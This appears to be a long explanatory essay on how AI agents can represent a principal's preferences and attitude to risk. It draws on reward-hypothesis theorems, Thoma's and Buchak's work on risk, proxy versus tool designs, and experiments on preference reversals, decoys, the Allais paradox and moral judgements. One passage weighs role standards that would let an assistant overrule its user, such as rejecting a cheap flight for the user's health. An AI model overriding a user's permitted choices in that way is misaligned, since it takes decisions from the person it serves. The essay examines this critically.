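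Using several scores also works. For example, the agent could count fish dinners and pasta dinners separately and require at least one of each. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, in batches of 200, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their aims at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a real principal would meet the problem. Abel and colleagues also provide a result more useful to designers, an efficient algorithm that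 finds a suitable reward function for a given task and environment or reports that none exists.

Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments while no single reward function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a correct reward function in advance, even if writing one for each environment would be easy.

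### When a scalar reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility when that step is added to the history.

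That reward may depend on everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that a fifth axiom is both necessary and sufficient in addition to the other four. They also provide a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, amounts to requiring that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where t is a single step, h is what follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference about what comes next, or remove it, but can't reverse it.

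The dinner plans break this axiom. After fish on Monday the principal prefers pasta on Tuesday, so u(pasta) would have to be higher than u(fish), but after pasta on Monday the principal prefers fish, so it would have to be lower. Allowing the reward to depend on the full history removes the contradiction, but Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. An agent that orders dinner needs to remember only a day or two, while one that manages someone's friendships might need years of history, and its designer might not know which parts matter.

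Critics of scalar rewards are most likely to reject completeness, the assumption that the principal can compare any two options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to expressions in a language. On their account, a reward's meaning is the preferences it refers to, so a reward of 7 means nothing in itself. If they are right, a number that ranks a hotel above a stay with a friend refers to nothing when the principal has no such ranking. More memory doesn't help, because the history doesn't contain the missing preference either.

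Limits on averages conflict with a different axiom, independence. Suppose a traveller wants the best hotel whose expected price is at most $200. Hotel A has a quality of 5 and costs $200, and hotel B has a quality of 9 and costs $300, so the traveller must take A. Then suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen hotel and a $100 hostel with a quality of 1. With A, the expected price is $150 and the expected quality is 3. With B, the expected price is $200 and the expected quality is 5, so B is now within the limit and better. Mixing the same hostel into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on expected totals can also violate continuity.

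### Testing whether a score is good enough

These theorems concern exact representation, and a designer may be content with a score that is right nearly all the time. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose a standard for deciding when one is good enough. It compares a scalar score with the judgement of a person or institution about the same actions in the same context. Optimising the score is justified if three conditions hold:

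- Ranking: within each context, the score orders the available actions much as the human judgement does, with an average rank correlation of at least ρ.
- Constraints: the action with the highest score breaks an active constraint with probability at most ε.
- Stress: under harder or unfamiliar conditions, the correlation falls by at most δᵣ and the probability of a violation rises by at most δ_c.

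Suppose a designer of a flight-booking agent sets ρ at 0.9, ε at 1%, δᵣ at 0.05 and δ_c at half a percentage point. On ordinary trips, the score's correlation with travellers' rankings is 0.93, and 0.6% of the flights booked land after the traveller's meeting has started. During an airline strike, the figures are 0.85 and 0.9%. Late arrivals have risen by 0.3 percentage points, which is within the tolerance, but the correlation has fallen by 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 allowed, so the score fails. The designer might still use it on ordinary days and have the agent ask the traveller during strikes.

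Zhou and colleagues also prove that a weighted score fails if it omits the facts that determine whether a constraint applies. For example, an assistant might score its actions only on helpfulness and accuracy. When a user asks it to summarise a document, it can either write the summary or first check that it has permission. It should write the summary if the document is the user's own, but check first if the document contains another person's private data. Each action may have the same helpfulness and accuracy scores in both situations, so any weighting of those scores selects the same action in both and is wrong in one of them. Zhou and colleagues add that this doesn't rule out scalar scores in principle, because a score can work once it includes the facts that determine which constraints apply.

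The proposal comes from a position paper, without experimental results to support it. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing systems on pairs of cases, like the two documents, in which the request looks the same but the context calls for different actions.

A score can also meet the ranking condition while putting the wrong option first. Suppose there are ten flights, and the score puts the traveller's fourth choice first but keeps the other nine in the right order. The rank correlation, by Spearman's formula, is about 0.93. An agent that books the top-scored flight would pass a threshold of 0.9 while always booking the fourth-best flight. A designer should therefore also measure how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. The condition also assumes that someone can rank the actions, so it can't be applied directly where the principal has no ranking.

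### What an adviser's recommendations reveal

A principal who uses a company's assistant usually sees its recommendations but not its score. Kops and Tsakas study what an observer can infer from recommendations alone. They use the model described earlier, in which the adviser may misread the menu. Their basic assumption is that enlarging a menu can only add to the options the adviser takes into account.

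Suppose the adviser recommends flight A when offered A and B. This doesn't show that it ranks A above B, because it may have overlooked B. But if it recommends B when B is the only flight, it has noticed B there and must also notice it when offered both flights. Its recommendation of A then shows that it ranks A higher. If the adviser never recommends flight C, an observer can't tell whether it ranks C low or has never noticed it.

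Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can recover the adviser's whole ranking under a stronger assumption about how the adviser reads menus. The assumption is that the adviser reads one menu as contained in another only when it really is. Such an adviser may still systematically mistake each option for another, and so recommend something that isn't on the menu. If a further condition rules out such mistakes, the model covers exactly those advisers that satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under that axiom, an adviser that recommends x when y is available never recommends y when x is available.

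An adviser that respects its principal's manners breaks this axiom. It recommends a pear when one apple is left and an apple when there are two. Misreading the menu can't explain this either, if the adviser recommends a pear when there are only pears and the apple when there is nothing else. It notices the apple and prefers it to a pear when choosing from the larger tray, so in the model it should recommend the apple from the smaller tray too. An auditor who listed the options simply as fruits would conclude that the adviser had no stable preferences, even though its advice was right both times.

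## Philosophical arguments about choosing for someone else

A patient with a life-threatening condition can choose between two treatments. The first will certainly shorten their life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. The patient values every year equally. The second treatment takes away fewer years on average (1.8), but many people would accept the certain loss of two years to avoid the chance of losing 18. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, who uses this example in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), finds both choices intuitively reasonable. Someone choosing for the patient therefore needs an attitude to risk as well as the value and probability of each outcome. That attitude could be the patient's, their own or one that a rule prescribes.

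The designer of an AI agent has to settle the same question. The procedure described earlier, which finds a person's utilities by offering them gambles, builds that person's caution into the utilities. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma observes that designers usually instead score each outcome by how well it meets the agent's goals, then have the agent maximise the average score. Such an agent is risk-neutral, so it ranks a certain score of 5 and a coin toss between 0 and 10 equally.

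A designer can add caution in several ways. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory leaves the scores alone and changes the weight on the probabilities. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For the risky treatment, this gives

−18 + r(0.9) × 18

If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average, −1.8. If r(p) = p², it is about −3.4, so the patient takes a certain loss of 2 instead.

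Thoma distinguishes three views of whose attitude to risk should count when one person chooses for another. On the first, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the second, everyone must apply the same attitude when choosing for others. On the third, the chooser must defer to the person affected. Buchak thinks we have to defer to a person's attitude when we know it, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious for other people than for ourselves. Ordinary behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose for them. She suggests that the case for deference may be stronger when the chooser takes over a decision the person would normally make, which is most of what a booking or shopping agent does.

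### Acting for a user or for a designer

The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is the question of whom an artificial agent stands in for. It might stand in for the person who would otherwise have made the choice, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or regulator.

In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team is certain to save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, which is 1.5 on average. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue. If the system stands in for that coordinator, it should be able to make the same choice.

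The system's designer, however, decides how it will handle every such case. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the chance saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the probability of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. She considers it unreasonable for the designer to choose the certain rescue every time. An agent that stands in for the designer should therefore be risk-neutral in each case, even where a thoughtful human coordinator would not be.

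A self-driving car raises the same problem. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills a pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that it kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, but over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes would kill about 200.

The designer's near-certainty depends on how large the advantage is. Thoma also considers a rescue with a 34% chance of saving three people, which would save 1.02 people on average. Over 100 cases, there is about a 46% chance that taking the risk every time would save fewer people than always playing safe. It would take nearly 50,000 cases to reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000. An argument from large numbers is therefore weak for an agent that rarely faces a given choice, or whose options are nearly equal on average.

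Both answers have drawbacks. If designers impose risk neutrality, users have to live with decisions they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make. If designers follow each user's caution, more people may die overall. Thoma doesn't think the right answer is obvious and says it may vary with context.

### One bet and a hundred bets

Suppose someone offers you a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. The bet has the same structure as the rescue, where taking the chance saves either two more people or one fewer than saving one person for certain. Many people would refuse the bet, and the refusal is easy to defend, since they have an even chance of losing $100 and no later bets to make up the loss. In a long series of such bets, later wins would probably make up for the losses, so refusing would be harder to defend.

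| Number of bets | Expected gain | Chance of an overall loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | $100 |
| 10 | $500 | 17% | $1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.04% (about 1 in 2,300) | $10,000 |

Over 100 bets, a person loses money only if they win 33 or fewer. With 33 wins they collect $6,600 and pay out $6,700.

Many people would refuse a single bet but accept a series of 100. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1963 that this is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Suppose a person would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth, and has already played 99. Whatever the results so far, they would rather stop than play once more, so they must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none, so they should refuse the 100 bets. Each step relies on the independence axiom. The argument requires them to refuse the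 single bet only at levels of wealth they could reach during the series, from $9,900 below their present wealth to $19,800 above it.

The argument doesn't show which attitude the person should change. They could accept the single bet or refuse all 100, and each policy fits some utility function. If their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, they accept the single bet whenever they own more than $200. If it is −e^(−ax), where x is wealth in dollars and a is above about 0.0048, they refuse any number of these bets. But someone that cautious would also turn down a coin toss that loses $145 or wins a billion dollars. Most people would find this a good reason to accept the single bet. That reason depends on their view of the billion-dollar bet and doesn't follow from the axioms alone.

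They could also keep both attitudes and give up the independence axiom, as Buchak's theory does. With r(p) = p², the single bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, so the person refuses it. The 100 bets together score about +$4,150, so the person accepts them. But an agent that used this rule to score each bet separately would refuse every one and miss an almost certain gain. Its designer would have to decide which choices it should consider together.

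Thoma notes that nobody in her cases is inconsistent, because the user faces one choice and the designer faces many. But no individual user receives the designer's almost certain total. If 100 users each take one bet, about 50 of them lose $100 and nobody receives $5,000. The policy doesn't change any user's odds, so, as Thoma says, a risk-averse user has no reason to endorse it.

Deferring to every user's attitude to risk can also be wasteful. Suppose one coin toss settles bets for two people, so that one wins $200 whenever the other loses $100. Together they gain $100 whatever happens, but each refuses when considering only their own bet. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites several proofs of a general conflict between respecting each person's attitude to risk and choosing what is certain to turn out better overall. The two people could solve the problem by agreeing to share the winnings.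 Without such an agreement, a designer who accepts the bets needs a reason to set one user's gain against another's loss. A regulator trying to reduce road deaths has such a reason, but a company whose agent gambles with each customer's own money has a much weaker case.

Thoma accepts that risk neutrality may also be right from a single principal's own point of view when that person faces the same kind of choice many times. An agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a year for one person should therefore be close to risk-neutral about a $10 difference in price, as long as the risks are independent. It can still be very cautious about a travel connection that might make its principal miss a wedding.

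### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask how developers should set an agent's attitude to risk. In their example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner. Both value a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and are sure they can get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate goes to the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their values and the probabilities would make the same choice for both, and one of them would be unhappy with it.

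The report sets out two models. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer fixes or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and users choose among the tools on offer. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare proxies to lawyers and personal assistants, who speak for their clients, and say that doctors and travel agents do not represent people in this way. Developers can also mix the two models, for example by copying the user's attitude within limits or by letting the user partly adjust a default.

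The choice between the proxy and tool models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a cautious person finds out that their financial adviser gambled with their retirement savings and won. If they were cautious only to protect their money, they have lost nothing. If they object to anyone taking such risks with their savings, the adviser has wronged them even though they are richer. People who object to the risk itself need a proxy, but a tool that reliably produces good results may be enough for people who only want to protect their money.

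A proxy has to learn its user's attitude to risk in some detail. It could observe past behaviour, follow written instructions or ask the user to choose between gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles, because the answers vary with the method and the subject. They suggest starting with a single question about how willing the user is to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorting users into five broad groups. In their illustration, the agent gets a user who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, one who answers between 4 and 6 three hours before, and one who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent can then adjust to the user's behaviour, but only within the same area of life, so what it learns about airports doesn't affect how it invests the user's savings.

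With a tool, much of the measurement is done on the product instead of the user. The developer tests each version and publishes its record, such as the share of flights its users missed and the hours they spent waiting at airports. Retirement plans already offer a choice of this kind. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which a conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000 between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive portfolio would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. People who can't put a number on their own risk aversion can still choose between those records.

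Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards treating agents as tools, because they doubt that developers can measure individual attitudes to risk precisely and want developers to be able to refuse reckless settings. Their proposal still sorts users by risk attitude, so the practical disagreement is about how closely an agent should match its user and who sets the limits.

Any agent also needs a default attitude to risk for users it knows nothing about. Buchak's rule is to assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In Buchak's example, the driver of a shared car with broken seat belts needs the passengers' permission to set off, but not to arrive late because they stopped to fix the belts. Buchak (2026) connects choices of this kind with the problem of distributing benefits and burdens among people. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that someone who misses a good chance of a gain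 also has grounds for complaint, and that giving losses priority over missed gains already assumes a strong aversion to risk. The objection is persuasive for investments and airport waits, but less so where the possible loss is a serious injury, as in the seat belt example.

### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should not aim to satisfy its user's preferences. Preferences change over time, and other people help to form them. An agent that serves only current preferences may manipulate its user, as described earlier. An agent that also counts future preferences has to weigh the user's current preferences against those they may have later, and neither set determines how to do this.

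They propose that an agent should meet the standards of its role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. A good assistant, on their account, admits that it may not know what the person wants and doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When the person can't rank two options, it helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It pays attention to the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request. It also respects other people, so if an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might try to talk them out of it, and it might refuse to help.

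The proposal partly describes what developers already do. The people who compare a language model's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not what they want for their own lives. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) agrees and adds that these judgements don't update as users and the world change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related complaint that a ranking of options leaves out why someone holds it. An app that treats scrolling as evidence of what its users want can't detect that they are losing touch with their friends.

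A defender of utility functions can accept nearly all of this. The axioms allow any aim, so a designer could write a utility function that scores how well the agent assists its user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give reasons to change what the agent aims at, but not reasons to think the new aim can't be represented with numbers.

Standards also conflict, and the agent then has to trade one off against another. Suppose an assistant should protect its user from avoidable losses and should not interrupt them needlessly. When buying a nonrefundable ticket, it checks with the user if there is a 10% chance of wasting $300 (an average loss of $30), but goes ahead if there is a 5% chance of wasting $400 (an average loss of $20). If it is risk-neutral, it is treating an interruption as costing the user between $20 and $30. Without a consistent figure, it might interrupt the user over small average losses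 and accept larger ones without asking.

This reply shows that an assistant needs trade-offs within a situation, but not that the same trade-offs fit every situation. An interruption is worse during a job interview than on a quiet afternoon, for example. Weights that vary with context could handle the difference, but a description of the role doesn't specify them, so someone still has to choose them or learn them from users.

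A more serious worry is that a role can permit the agent to overrule the person it serves. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that role-appropriate standards may sometimes override preferences to support people better. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) defends a fixed minimum standard for AI systems and accepts that it would exclude a vast range of people's actual preferences. Most people would want an assistant to refuse to help with an assault. It is harder to justify an assistant that rejects a cheap overnight flight because its user has said they value their health. The user may have decided that the savings were worth the lost sleep.

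Respect for the user's autonomy, which counts against this sort of interference, is one of several standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, and the people who negotiate the assistant's role decide how much weight it gets. Those people would also have to settle Thoma's question. A group setting rules for millions of assistants sees the combined results across users, as a regulator does, and may prefer a policy that many individual users would reject.

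Human professions offer a way to limit the problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. An AI agent following the same rule could decline the purchase and tell its user why, leaving them free to buy the coins elsewhere, but it could not secretly buy an index fund instead.

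## Studies of how stable people's preferences are

An agent can copy its principal's trade-offs or attitude to risk only if these are stable. Psychologists and economists have tested for this stability by asking people the same question in two equivalent forms, or on several days. If people's trade-offs are stable, their answers should agree.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. After an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone with a utility function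 should ask more for the bet they chose, but many students chose the safe bet and asked more for the long shot.

| Experiment | Of those choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

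The students with real money at stake answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. A roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet, and the student sold the bet if the offer was at least the price they had named. Under this procedure, nobody can gain by naming a price other than what the bet is worth to them.

Careless answers can't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted a model in which each person has one true ranking of each pair of bets and sometimes misreports it. With the parameter values that best fit the data, the model predicts equal numbers of reversals in each direction, but in the first experiment reversals in one direction made up 42.5% of all responses and reversals in the other made up 3.1%. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because students who chose the safe bet rated the strength of that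 preference at about 3.1 out of 4, whether or not they later reversed it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the experiment with buying prices, the size of the possible win affected only the prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only the choices.

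In a follow-up interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student said he was satisfied with his answers about two bets. All three times he was asked to choose, he had picked the safe bet, a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, over the long shot, an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. But his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. These answers imply that he would buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each time. An agent acting for him would pick the safe bet if it had learned from his choices and the long shot if it had learned from his prices.

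The experimenters pressed 11 of the 14 students to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing how a money pump would exploit them. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

### Adding an option that hardly anyone wants

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products in six categories, with each product described by two attributes. In one example, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and is rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while another costs $2.60 and is rated 70. A third beer, the decoy, is rated 40 and costs $1.80, so it is worse than the first beer at the same price, but cheaper than the second.

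Adding a decoy, a product plainly worse than one of the others (the target), raised the share of students choosing the target by 9.2 percentage points on average, a result known as the attraction effect. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%. If students had ranked the products in a fixed order, the decoys would have made almost no difference, because students picked them only 2% of the time. The decoys with the largest effect extended the range of the attribute on which the target was weak. For example, adding a beer rated 40 may make a target rated 50 seem closer to a competitor rated 70.

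The effect was much weaker when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Excluding the few cases where someone had picked a decoy, there were 541 pairs of choices, and the students switched in 109. In 69 of these they had picked the target only when the decoy was there, and in 40 only when it was absent. If random switching is equally common in both directions, it accounts for about 80 of the switches, and the decoys changed only about 29 choices, or 5% of the 541 pairs. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students simply repeated their earlier choices, which would hide part of the effect.

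The effect also varied by product, from 16 points for televisions to 2 points for lotteries. Huber and colleagues expected it to weaken in more complicated choices, where a decoy is harder to spot. In *Testing the asymmetric dominance effect and its explanations*, Castillo notes that researchers had observed the effect in many settings but were still debating it more than 30 years later.

A shopping agent that scores each product separately is not affected by decoys. An agent trained to imitate its principal's purchases might learn to be influenced by them, and a shop could then change what it chooses by listing a product that nobody buys.

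### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that test the independence axiom. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain, and prefer D to C because a 10% chance of 500 million seems better than an 11% chance of 100 million. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, so only the first 11 tickets can justify a preference between them. The same is true of C and D. On the first 11 tickets, C is identical to A and D is identical to B, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

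The utilities show the same contradiction. Preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring D to C means that 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0), which simplifies to exactly the opposite inequality. No utility function fits both choices, however cautious the person is. (Ellis and Huang include questions of this type in their tests of AI agents.)

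The Allais paradox does not appear consistently in experiments. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. The standard pattern (A and D) was significantly more common than the reverse pattern (B and C) in 38 experiments, the reverse pattern was more common in 16, and the other 27 showed no significant difference.

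How often people choose consistently with expected utility depends heavily on the design of the experiment. In data that Blavatskyy and colleagues took from a study by Huck and Müller, the size of the prizes mattered more than whether they were real. In a sample of the Dutch public, 51% chose consistently when the prizes were imaginary millions, 79% when they were imaginary but no more than about $28, and 74% when prizes of that smaller size were real. In another study, describing gambles over the same huge prizes as a sequence of simpler draws raised consistency from 50% to 72%. The reverse of Allais's pattern tends to appear when the riskier option adds equal chances of the best and worst prizes. In Allais's own example, it adds a 10% chance of the best and a 1% chance of the worst.

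A related finding, the common-ratio effect, has held up somewhat better. Some people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so this pattern also violates independence. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found the standard effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

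People can violate independence even in experiments that these counts record as finding no paradox. In one small experiment in the Allais data, 30% of people violated the axiom with the standard pair of choices and 30% with the reverse pair. Because the two groups were the same size, the experiment counts as finding no paradox, even though 60% of participants violated the axiom. A designer who wants to know whether a utility function fits one principal needs that person's rate of violations rather than the difference between two groups.

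Some violations may also reflect a real concern. Stecher and co-authors (2020) found experimental support for a "zero effect", an aversion to receiving nothing. Someone might dislike any option that could leave them with nothing, which would count against B but not A, and against both C and D. This is different from assigning a low value to u(0), which can't produce the Allais choices because the contradiction holds whatever u(0) is. An agent that "corrected" this person's choices would override something they care about.

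### Constructing or discovering a preference

One interpretation of these results is that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them. They know, for example, that they like money and dislike losing, but they have not already decided how much larger a prize must be to make up for a lower chance of winning it. Their answer therefore depends on whether the question draws attention to the chance or the prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that researchers should be suspicious of utility functions inferred from prices or choices, because the inferred values are likely to change with the type of question.

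The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but need practice and something at stake before their answers reflect them. Some of the Allais data supports this. In one experiment, 70% of professional traders chose consistently, compared with 47% of students. The traders' violations were split almost evenly between the two inconsistent patterns. In another experiment, consistency rose from 26% to 48% after participants experienced arbitrage, in which others profit from inconsistent choices. A group that only heard about arbitrage improved by about as much, from 33% to 54%.

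But about half of the participants were still inconsistent after this training, and people's preferences still reversed between choosing and pricing when they played for real money and when they repeated the task. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who presumably had more betting experience than the students.

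Each view is probably right about some choices. Someone who flies every week has had many chances to learn what a long layover is like, so an agent could reasonably expect them to have a stable preference about layovers. The same person may never have thought about how much privacy they would give up for a discount, so the agent's first question about it may create the preference that the agent records.

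### The same patients on different days

Choices between gambles are unfamiliar, and people may not care much about them. Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere have studied a more serious question, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Developers have proposed training AI systems on people's answers to questions like this, usually after asking each person once.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge 60 pairs of imaginary patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would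 gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards.

People gave their own less common answer 12–14% of the time on the three pairs that divided opinion, and 1% of the time or less on the three clear cases. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answers throughout. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones (for the pair above, 13.7 seconds against 9.1), so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency.

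Answers were least stable when a person's estimated scores for the two patients were close. This is a problem for any method that learns trade-offs from comparisons, because close cases reveal the most about how someone weighs ten years of life against a dependant.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the small amount of data in each session, since even models of a simulated person who applied one fixed rule perfectly agreed only 89% of the time across sessions. The gap between 80% and 89% is still evidence that people changed how they decided.

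A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated cases about 6–20% of the time. Some participants relied more and more on the factor they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants could have been getting tired or could have worked out what they believed. An agent should ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but it can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. For the people whose preferences were least stable, a model trained on one session also tended to become less accurate over later sessions.

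### Decisions that a weighted sum misses

Models of such judgements often give each feature of a patient a fixed weight and add up the results. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they made these decisions. Many said that assigning weights best described what they did, but they couldn't give precise weights, and they often described doing something else when they explained their decisions.

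Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not whether there were one or two. Suppose this person would give up five years of expected life to favour a patient with one child over a patient with none, but wouldn't give up even one year to favour a patient with two children over a patient with one. In a weighted sum where each child is worth w points and each year v points, w must be more than 5v and also less than v, which is impossible when both are positive. The designer can solve this by replacing the number of children with a yes-or-no feature for whether the patient has any. A weighted sum is only one kind of utility function, so its failure here doesn't rule out the others.

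Another participant's rule causes more trouble. This person looked at years of life first, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 12 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 0 |

X and Y are close in years, so X beats Y on dependants, and Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z are four years apart, so Z beats X. These choices form a cycle, which no method of scoring each patient separately can reproduce. The rule is a sensible way to simplify a hard decision between two patients, but it gives no answer when all three need the same kidney.

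Participants also weighted the same factor differently from case to case. Some counted dependants only if the patient or the children were young, and one gave more weight to waiting time when the other differences were small. While explaining a factor, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether it mattered. Six were unsure of their decisions, some because they wanted more information about the patients.

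### Noise, error and context

A traveller might pick the cheaper flight on Monday and the faster one on Thursday. The inconsistency could be noise, an error or a response to something that changed in between, and the agent should react differently to each.

If a traveller's answers about flights change because of noise, the traveller has one underlying preference and sometimes misreports it, so asking again helps. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, as the average participant did on one of Boerstler and colleagues' divisive pairs, will give it in at least two of three independent answers about 95% of the time. The agent can keep a single utility function as long as it allows for mistakes. But repeating the question is unlikely to help if the traveller can't rank the flights at all.

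An error is something the traveller would correct on seeing it, such as overlooking a baggage fee or falling for a decoy. Asking the same question again may only repeat the error. The agent should show the two conflicting answers together and let the traveller decide which to change. It should do this gently. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewers became increasingly directive with students who resisted, so some of the nine who changed their answers may have been giving in to pressure.

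If the traveller is responding to context, both answers are right, as with the earlier work and holiday flights. The agent needs to find out what changed and take it into account. It can test its guess by changing one detail of a hypothetical trip at a time. If the same detail repeatedly shifts the traveller's answer, the shift isn't noise, but it could still be a systematic error like the attraction effect. The agent therefore also has to ask the traveller whether that detail should matter.

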